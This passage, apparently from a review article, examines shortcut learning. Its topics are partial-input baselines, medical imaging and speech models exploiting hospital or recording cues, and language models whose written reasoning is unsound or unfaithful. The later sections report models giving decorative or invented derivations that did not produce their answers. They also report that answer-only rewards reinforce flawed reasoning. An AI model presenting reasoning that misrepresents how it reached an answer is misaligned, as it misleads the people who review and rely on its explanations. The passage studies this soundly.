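A small gain is weaker evidence than a large one, because a better text-only model might find patterns that Qwen2-7B missed, and no text-only model can find a cue that involves the image.

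### Whether models ignore an image they have

A model that answers well without the image may still use the image when it is there. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly without the image and 60 with it, including all of the first 40. Adding the image turned 20 wrong answers into correct ones. The other 40 correct answers might rest on the text, the image or both, so anywhere from 20 to 60 of the correct answers could draw on the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) acknowledges that one cannot tell from the output alone whether a model ignored an image, and uses a comparison of answers with and without the image as a proxy.

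Gururangan and colleagues divided the sentence pairs in the SNLI test set into easy ones, which a classifier that saw only the hypothesis had labelled correctly, and hard ones, which it had mislabelled. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that used only those cues would have got few of the hard pairs right, so the 72.7% score is also good evidence that the model used the premise.

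Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this directly. They started with pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise, but not the hypothesis, so that the correct label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis was that a girl was riding her ox in a desert. She was in a green field in the original premise and in the Sahara in the new one, which changed the correct label from contradiction to entailment.

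RoBERTa, a language model trained on both sentences in each pair, labelled about 73% of the 300 rewritten SNLI pairs correctly. A model that ignored the premise would have kept its old answer on these pairs and been wrong. RoBERTa scored 42% on pairs changed from neutral to entailment, and about 75% on 300 examples from a related task.

The title of their article is still too sweeping, because it generalises from one model and two collections. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covers more tasks and finds that models trained on the full input may rely on only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

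The same approach works for images. Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they took as a sign that it was not really combining the image with the text. The result also supports a more favourable reading. The text was the same in both versions, so a model that ignored the image could only get both versions of a question right by changing its answer at random. Since 83.3% and 51.7% add up to 135%, GPT-5 must have got both versions right for at least 35% of the questions, which suggests that its answers often followed the image, although not as often as they should have.

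### Editing one cue at a time

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined withholding with edits to individual questions. They collected 7,706 medical questions with images from six sources and tested 13 configurations of openly available models on four versions of each question.

| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
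| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Guessing would score about 22%. The models kept 79% of their accuracy above that level without the image, and 19% with only the options. The image added about 14 points when the models had no question text but only about 9 when they had it, so the image and the text seem to supply some of the same information. Part of that information is legitimate, because the text often includes symptoms and a medical history that a doctor would also use.

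To test whether particular cues affected the answers, Wang and colleagues made what they call matched repairs. They reworded the options to weaken one cue while keeping the question's medical point and right answer the same. They then compared 17 model configurations on the original and repaired questions, with the images included, and ran each version 20 times.

| Cue in the original question | Repair | Pairs | Change in accuracy |
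|---|---|---|---|
| The right option is the longest | Lengthen one or two wrong options | 306 | −6.58 points |
| Only the right option mentions a place, direction or source | Reword the options so that it no longer stands out | 101 | −4.77 points |
| Wrong options contain words like "always" or "never" | Remove the conspicuous wording | 101 | −3.50 points |

These repairs give stronger evidence that a model relies on a cue than withholding the image does. Without the image, a model has to answer some other way, which may not be how it normally answers. With a repaired question, it still has the image, the question and all the options, so any change in its answers reflects its normal behaviour. Withholding the image also removes many things at once, whereas a repair aims to change only one. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) makes a similar distinction in another setting. A good partial-input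 score shows that a cue exists, while moving the cue within an otherwise identical example shows whether a model follows it.

The wrong answers also changed as we would expect if models were using the length cue. Models chose the lengthened options 9.47 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.87 points less often. If the repairs had just made the questions harder, the extra errors should have been spread over all the wrong options.

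A longer wrong option might also be more medically convincing, so Wang and colleagues left the wrong options alone and shortened the right one. When models saw only the options, they chose the right one 6.79 points less often after this edit. On 21 questions whose text had not changed, the difference was only 0.27 points. Shortening an option can remove useful detail, so this check is also imperfect, but the two edits have different weaknesses and gave similar results. Reviewers judged 142 of 150 sampled repairs medically valid.

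The effects are real but small compared with the whole score. The 306 repaired questions are 4% of the collection, so a loss of 6.58 points on them would lower overall accuracy by about 0.26 points. The right option was the longest in about 22% of all questions. If the effect were the same in all of these, it would account for about 1.4 points of overall accuracy. The effect also varied between models. The smallest Qwen3.5 models lost 7 to 11 points when the length cue was removed, while GPT-5.4 lost 1.8, which could be chance.

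A cue can appear in a model's explanation even when the model's answer doesn't depend on it. In a similar experiment with 200 images, Wang and colleagues erased arrows, circles and other marks that pointed to the answer. The marks had often appeared in some models' explanations, but those models did about as well without them. GPT-5.4's score fell by only 0.05 points, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's fell by 3.55.

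### Removing the questions that models can answer blind

Designers often respond to these findings by discarding the questions that models answered without the image. Asadi and colleagues did this for three sets of questions, removing every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 514 of the 2,000 questions in MedXpertQA-MM.

Luck accounts for many of these removals. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), and the procedure would discard those questions even though nothing was wrong with them. The observed share was 74%.

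The questions that remain are also unusual, because every model answered them incorrectly from the text alone. On MicroVQA, a set of questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images fell from 61.5% to 15.4% after the removals. That is below the 20% expected from guessing, but GPT-5.1 may still have got something from the images, since a model that ignored them and repeated its text-only answers would have scored zero.

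On the final set of 1,000 questions in *MedQA-MM*, models given only the question and options scored 5.21%, far below chance. The selection probably favoured questions whose text points to a wrong answer. Models even did slightly better with only the image and options (28.47%) than with the question included as well (26.59%).

Removing questions can also create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a designer removes all the contradictions containing the word "no", then "no" becomes a sign that a sentence is not a contradiction.

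Brown and colleagues wrote rules to remove the most predictable questions from VSI-Bench, 54% of the total. For the video model trained on template questions, this widened the gap between scores with and without the videos from 12.4 to 16.7 points. They also removed the same share of questions at random, a control the other two studies lacked, and the gap stayed at 12.4. An automatic version of the procedure widened it to between 14.1 and 14.7. They did not repeat the blind training on the reduced test, so that test may contain new patterns that a text-only model could learn.

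## Medical models that relied on the wrong signs

Clinical data contain unintended cues. Hospitals use different scanners, treat different patients and label their records differently, so traces of where an image came from can correlate with the diagnosis. Researchers uncovered the best-known cases between 2018 and 2024, and studies from 2025 and 2026 report that newer models rely on similar cues.

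### Pneumonia and the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used X-rays from a third hospital system, in Indiana, only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

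A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. So it did no worse in Indiana than at either hospital it was trained on, and its AUC was high only when the researchers combined the two hospitals' X-rays.

Mixing helped because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH's. A program could ignore the lungs and give every Mount Sinai X-ray one score and every NIH X-ray a lower one. If an X-ray with pneumonia is paired at random with one without, there is about a 73% chance that the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH, so the program ranks them correctly. In another 25% of pairs, both come from the same hospital and get the same score, which counts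 as half right. The program's AUC is therefore about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program.

A separate network identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two sources. Heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But most other parts of the picture also indicated the hospital, so erasing the token would not have hidden where the X-ray came from.

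To test whether networks used this information, the researchers built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals combined | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
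| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the networks did on X-rays from the hospitals they were trained on and the worse they did on those from Indiana. This is stronger evidence that the networks relied on the hospital than the original fall from 0.931 to 0.815, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the 3,807 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

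Delzer and Bender overstate the case when they write that a pneumonia model of this kind used hospital markers rather than signs of lung disease. A network that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.5 within a single hospital. But even within one hospital, some of the performance may have come from cues other than signs of lung disease. A network could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency ones without error, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients.

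### Hip fractures and the scanner

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, studied 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture. Their classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. It was also possible to identify the scanner model from the X-rays almost perfectly, and to predict to some extent whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. A classifier given only such facts about the hospital's procedures, without the X-rays, had an AUC of 0.89.

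To find out what the image model depended on, the researchers changed which patients were in the test set but did not alter the X-rays. They paired each X-ray showing a fracture with one from a similar patient without a fracture, so the characteristics used for matching no longer indicated who had a fracture.

| How they chose the X-rays without fractures | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
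| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on scanner, department, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With everything matched, the model did no better than guessing. Matching only on age and sex, which is more common, would not have revealed the problem.

The model was crude, though. It shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, which could easily have lost a thin fracture line. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of those numbers. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on another group's model, which zoomed in on the hip joint at higher resolution and was trained on far more fractures. Its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although there were fewer variables to match. Fracture models can therefore depend entirely on the circumstances of the X-ray, but not all of them do.

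### COVID-19 X-rays from two sources

Developers trained many early COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources separated the classes perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this setup with 408 positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on held-back X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on the first dataset, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

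The researchers checked other explanations. Because journals may prefer to print obvious cases, the researchers tried counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the gap remained. Simpler networks did no better. Heat maps highlighted the markers that show which side of the body is which. When the researchers swapped these markers between one positive and one negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose about a millionfold. Of 1,000 random patches of the same size, only four raised the odds more.

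DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from real signs of disease, because half of it disappeared on data from elsewhere and part of the rest probably came from cues that both collections share. This is plausible, but they did not measure how much came from shared cues.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later found that image sharpness and contrast alone could separate the classes in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists assembled. Three collections curated by medical professionals lacked these two cues, though they may have had others.

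### Knee X-rays and beer

In 2024, Brandon Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls the networks' accuracy surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls it moderate.

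A knee X-ray doesn't directly show whether someone drinks beer, so even moderate accuracy above chance must come from something else that goes with beer drinking. The researchers point to differences in equipment and clinical sites. Age, sex and weight may also have helped, since Badgeley and colleagues could estimate all three from hip X-rays. When Hill's group tried to remove one cue, the networks learned another. The experiment shows that the collection contains many usable cues, but not that a network trained on it to detect arthritis would rely on them.

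### Tissue slides in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has focused on pathology, the diagnosis of disease from thin slices of tissue. Many new classifiers build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that does for slides what CLIP does for photographs. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) summarises two comparisons of such models. In one, researchers could predict which medical centre a slide came from with 93 to 99% accuracy for nine of ten models. In the other, none of 20 models was fully robust to differences between centres, and correcting both the slides' colours and the models' output did not eliminate the resulting drops in performance.

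A model can contain information about which medical centre an image came from without a classifier using that information for diagnosis. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) proposes a score for this use, which combines the classifier's performance with how far that performance falls as the link between centre and diagnosis gets stronger. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that shortcuts reduced performance less in models whose representation of a slide reflected its biology more than its origin.

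The cue can also be biological. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues examined models that predict a tumour's mutations from its appearance, as a cheap substitute for molecular tests. Their analysis covered 8,221 patients with four types of cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI models cheating in biomarker predictions* (2026). Mutations in the gene BRAF, for example, often occur together with a feature called microsatellite instability, so a model can predict the mutation by recognising the instability.

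When the researchers looked only at tumours with the instability, or only at high-grade ones, accuracy fell substantially. According to Technology Networks' *AI Cancer Tools Risk “Shortcut Learning”*, some models were just over 80% accurate. Pathologists already record tumour grade, and predictions from grade alone were about 75% accurate. The instability is a real property of the tumour, but a doctor choosing a drug that targets BRAF needs to know about the mutation itself.

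### Diagnoses from silence

Audio recordings can also contain unintended cues. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) studied the Pitt corpus, a widely used set of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. A speech model identified the disease with 97.2% accuracy from the full recordings. When the researchers kept only the silences, joined end to end so that the length of each pause was lost, accuracy was 98.9%.

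As with withheld images, a model's success on the silences alone does not prove that a model given the full recording used them. In a second test, Liu and colleagues reduced the background noise and evened out the volume, and accuracy fell to 63.1% on the silences and 82% on the full recordings. The same cleaning hardly changed accuracy on full recordings in Mandarin (81% before and 80.7% after), so it probably didn't damage the speech. The recording conditions explain much of the original 97.2% accuracy, but people's speech still seems to carry useful signs of the disease.

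Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same problem in five other collections in *All I Hear is Noise?*. They report F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms. A perfect score is 1. The table shows their results for the type of speech model that Liu and colleagues used.

| Collection | What the classifier predicted | Full recording | Silence only | Silence after noise reduction |
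|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of speech) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

The results are more mixed than Jouaiti and Ma's conclusion that, across all the collections, silence often did as well as full recordings or better. None of the other five results is as clear as the one for the Pitt corpus. On the two Parkinson's collections, silence from the original recordings did worse than the full audio with all three sets of sound features tested, though sometimes by only 0.01. UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so its result shows that the recording site is audible but not that the site reveals an illness. TORGO has 15 speakers, which leaves about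 three for testing. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of the participants are not depressed, and a program that always answered "not depressed" would score about 0.66.

### Testing at another hospital

A model may score lower at a second hospital because it has lost a cue, or because the patients or the labels are different. In the pneumonia study, all the Indiana patients were outpatients, while most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines used for inpatients too ill to be moved. The labels also differed. At Mount Sinai, an X-ray was labelled positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so the same X-ray might have received a different label elsewhere. Scores can also rise, and Zech and colleagues point out that a model developed on carelessly labelled records might do better on clear examples chosen by a doctor.

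A score that stays steady at a new hospital is ambiguous too. Networks that Zech and colleagues trained on one hospital did about as well in Indiana as at the original hospital (0.725 against 0.750 for the NIH network), but with 39 cases, a real fall could easily have gone undetected. The score may also stay steady because both hospitals share the misleading cue. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals. If more men than women had COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a cue at both.

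Testing a model on a hospital's own patients may be enough to justify using it there, but to find out what the model relies on, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for example by matching the patients, relabelling the X-rays or swapping a marker.

### Treatment as a cue

Some cues are common to most hospitals because they come from medical care. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and the tube is easier to see on an X-ray than the collapse, so a classifier can learn to detect the tube instead. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) describes this shortcut in two large public collections and in newer models that link images with text.

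Suppose 100 X-rays show a collapsed lung, and in 70 of them a doctor has already inserted a tube. A model that detects tubes finds those 70 patients and misses the 30 who still need treatment. It would do equally well at any other hospital with the same mix of patients, so testing it there would not expose the flaw. Zech and colleagues warn that such a model could miss untreated patients in an emergency department, though they did not observe this in practice.

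*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a similar cue. When researchers asked a general-purpose model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays, one of the main concepts it used was "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. Wires are real evidence of illness, because doctors attach them to patients they are worried about, but a prediction based on them only repeats what the doctor already suspected.

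Badgeley and colleagues argue that using such information is harmless, and even helpful, if a system makes the diagnosis by itself. That holds only while the hospital keeps the same scanners and routines. If the system advises a doctor, she may count the same evidence twice. Suppose 3% of patients have a hip fracture, and a recent fall multiplies the odds by four, raising the probability to 11%. If the model has already inferred the fall from the image and reports 11%, a doctor who then adjusts for the fall herself will estimate 33%.

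The researchers simulated this by combining the image model's score with the patient's details as if the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so this small difference doesn't show how far double counting exaggerates each patient's risk.

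## Correct answers with faulty stated reasoning

A language model can write out reasons for its answer, often as a chain of thought, a series of steps leading to the answer. An expert reading the reasons can tell whether the argument is invalid or rests on a false claim. But even a sound argument may have played no part in producing the answer, and nobody can discover that just by reading it.

### Physicians' reviews of stated reasons

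Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, tested GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepted images. They gave it 207 multiple-choice questions from the medical image quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and asked it to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason step by step to an answer. Nine physicians from different specialties, who could see the official explanation, marked each of the three parts as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

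GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 77.8% for the physicians without reference materials. But 35.5% of its correct answers had a flaw in at least one part of the reasoning, so about 53% of all its answers were correct with no flaw found. The image description was flawed in 27.2% of correct answers, the step-by-step reasoning in 12.4% and the medical knowledge in 8.9%. In one case, GPT-4V correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but did not recognise that two skin lesions, shown from different angles, had the same cause.

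Each question had one physician reviewer. When others repeated the review for 34 cases, they agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. Some of the flaws may have been minor omissions. But the physicians who answered more questions correctly themselves tended to find more flaws, so the weaker reviewers may have missed some.

GPT-4V is long out of date. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including three from November 2025, on 94 questions from the 2025 examination. Two radiologists rated each response's description of the images from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written it. The table counts a description as poor if its average rating was 2.5 or lower. GPT-5.1 gave 19 wrong answers and 34 poor descriptions, so at least 15 of the poor descriptions accompanied right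 answers. The last column gives this minimum for each model.

| Model | Right answers | Poor descriptions | Right answers with a poor description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 13 | 2 to 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75 | 27 | 8 to 27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75 | 34 | 15 to 34 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 35 | 11 to 35 |

One question was about a pregnant woman with an ovarian mass. All four models chose the correct diagnosis, a type of benign cyst. But GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 did not mention a nodule in the cyst's wall that could have been a sign of cancer, and GPT-5.1 placed the cyst on the wrong side of the body. Gemini 3 Pro described the nodule and explained why it was probably harmless. GPT-5.1 answered 73 of the 94 questions correctly without the images, so it often did not need a good description of the image to reach the right answer.

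More accurate models generally give better explanations, but not always. In *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, an earlier study by the same group (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025), both radiologists gave GPT-4 Turbo's responses a median rating of only 2, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's median ratings were 4 and 5. OpenAI's o3 was slightly more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro (72% against 70%), yet one of the radiologists rated o3's responses significantly lower.

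A model can score lower on accuracy than another even when its answer follows better from its stated reasoning. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes two models that both read a breast X-ray as normal. One chose the category recorded as correct, which contradicted its reading, and was marked right. The other, MedGemma, chose the category for a normal result, which followed from its reading, and was marked wrong.

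### Unsound derivations in mathematics

Reviewers can apply a stricter standard in mathematics, where each step should follow from what came before. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls a solution a false positive if its final answer is right but its derivation is unsound. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics reviewed solutions by a small model, Qwen3-4B, and sorted the faults into six types.

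| Type of fault | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | Dividing by x without checking that x is not zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Checking n = 1, 2 and 3, then declaring a rule for every n | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Jumping from confused or invalid work to the correct result | 21 |
| Unverified assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true of the largest one | 18 |
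| Errors that don't affect the answer | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the size of x | 15 |

Cancelling digits is a more serious fault than leaving out a check for zero. A student could add the check in one line, but cancelling digits is a false method that gives the wrong result for most fractions.

Mang and colleagues then tested four leading models of the time on 32 problems. The annotators found at least one unsound derivation among the right answers of every model:

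| Model | Unsound, out of right answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 11 of 26 |
| o4-mini | 12 of 25 |

The researchers chose the 32 problems because the small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with a sound derivation. They therefore tested the larger models only on problems that a model could get right with faulty reasoning, so the results are not general error rates. Each larger model also wrote only one solution per problem, and o4-mini's were so brief that the annotators sometimes had trouble judging them.

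One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers a and b satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude 4 Sonnet found one pair by trial, tried some others without success, and declared that there were no more. The answer, one, is correct. A sound solution can use the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product:

1 + 2a ≥ 2√(2a), 2 + 2b ≥ 4√b, 2a + b ≥ 2√(2ab)

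Multiplying these shows that the left side of the equation is always at least 32ab. The two sides are equal only if a = 1/2 and b = 1, so exactly one pair satisfies the equation. Claude's method would have given the same answer even if there had been a second pair it had not tried.

### Grading answers and grading steps

Training that rewards only final answers can reinforce unsound derivations. Qwen3-4B was trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which makes rewarded solutions more likely. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it relies on a half-remembered result and 40% of the time when it works through the problem. Its average rewards are then 0.6 and 0.4, so training makes it rely on half-remembered results more often.

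Mang and colleagues found signs that the model had answers available in advance. When it had to answer without any working, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other faults. They suspect that the model had memorised some answers, but the evidence is only a correlation. Having the answer does not necessarily improve the reasoning. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the correct answers and tested how well they could spot faulty steps. The answers made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons.

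As an alternative, Mang and colleagues rewarded the derivation. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model learned to grade solutions with it. The researchers report that training Qwen3-4B on these grades reduced miracle steps by 71%, from 175 to 50. However, that count leaves out solutions to which Gemini gave full marks. The annotators' own labels show a smaller improvement:

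| Reward in training | Right answers reviewed | Sound | Unsound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 403 | 251 | 152 (38%) |
| Marking scheme | 457 | 304 | 153 (33%) |

The model trained on the marking scheme gave a larger number of sound solutions, but about as many unsound ones as before. Some of the remaining faults were less serious. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model now wrote longer derivations.

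The researchers' largest reported gain depends on Gemini's grading of the solutions. On a set of competition problems, the share that the model solved with sound reasoning at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini was stricter than the annotators. It accepted only 9 of about 300 solutions they judged unsound, but rejected 93 of 555 they judged sound. Both percentages may therefore be too low, although Gemini was about equally strict with the two versions of the model.

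Teaching a model to imitate good reasoning can also make its reasoning steps worse. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on a stronger model's written solutions to medical examination questions. Its accuracy rose from 72.9% to 76.3%, but the share of its steps with a factual error rose from 30.6% to 50.3%. On the 784 questions it answered correctly both before and after training, that share rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, so discarding wrong answers would not have removed the problem.

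Another language model judged these steps, and the size of the increase depended on which model was the judge. But a clinical expert who did not know which model had written each step also found more errors after training (40.7%, up from 27.4%) and very few in the stronger model's steps (2.4%). Jiang and colleagues think the small model learned the style of an expert explanation without the knowledge behind it. A weaker model, Mistral-7B, improved in both accuracy and reasoning, so imitation does not always make reasoning worse.

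### Whether the reasoning produced the answer

A reviewer who finds no mistake in a model's stated reasoning still does not know whether the model used it to reach its answer. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cautions that its scores cannot show this. To find out, researchers have to change the evidence or the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, changed details in questions they gave to 14 language models, most of them small. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one medical question, Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about the acute form and recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning the researchers could read, 72.9% of such edits changed neither the answer nor the reasoning, and the reasoning did not mention the new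 detail.

That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because keeping the original answer was usually reasonable. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found that the original answer was still defensible in 98.5% of them. Sound reasoning can also leave out a detail that makes no difference. Stronger evidence is that accuracy hardly changed when Xu and colleagues corrupted the written reasoning and let the models continue from there, or when they did not ask for reasoning at all. But the models could still see the question and may have solved it from scratch.

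The role of the written reasoning also depends on how hard the question is. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At many points in each chain of thought, they tried to determine the model's final answer in three ways:

- They trained a small classifier to predict it from the model's internal activity.
- They cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once.
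- They asked another model whether the text so far indicated an answer.

On questions that mostly required recall, the first two methods often identified the final answer near the start, well before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance. They then improved together for DeepSeek-R1, but for GPT-OSS the text lagged somewhat behind the other two. The text therefore seems to reflect the model's reasoning more closely when the model has to work out the answer.

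When Boppana and colleagues stopped the models as soon as the classifier was confident, they cut up to 80% of the text on the recall questions, with similar accuracy. Most of that text had therefore added little to the answer, although later steps may still check an early guess.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied models that decide whether to use an external tool, such as a search engine. They could sometimes predict the decision before the model wrote any reasoning. Altering the internal signal for the decision reversed it in 7 to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the task, and the written reasoning then often justified the new decision. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, describes a related finding by Anthropic's researchers, who traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases in which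 it invented a plausible derivation to fit an answer it had been given.

An invalid step in a model's stated reasoning can be a clue that the model reached its answer some other way. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) searches for right answers whose stated argument depends on an illogical step that the model never acknowledges. Inferring a different route from such a step is reasonable when the problem is so hard that a bad argument would be very unlikely to get it right. But a bad step can also produce the right answer, as when someone cancels the 6s in 16/64 and gets 1/4.

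### Proofs checked by computer

In some mathematical work, neither fault can make the result unreliable. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer program can check every step against fixed rules. A writer who cancels a factor from an equation must prove that the factor is not zero, and one who claims that only one pair of numbers satisfies an equation must prove that no other pair does. Lean rejects a conclusion that lacks a valid derivation, even if the conclusion is true.

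In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a Lean proof. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives, must grow exponentially with the number of values. Because a computer checked every step of the refutation, the result stands whether the model reasoned its way there, adapted something it remembered or succeeded after many failed attempts. It would also stand if the model's own account of the discovery were wrong.

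People still need to read the formal statement of a theorem to confirm that it matches what they mean, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof. There are no rules like those of formal proof for getting from the pixels of a photograph to the label "cow". A physician who reviews a model's reasons has to look at the scan to see whether the nodule they mention is there.

A machine-checked proof establishes only its own theorem. A model that had memorised the proof could reproduce it and still fail on a slightly different problem.
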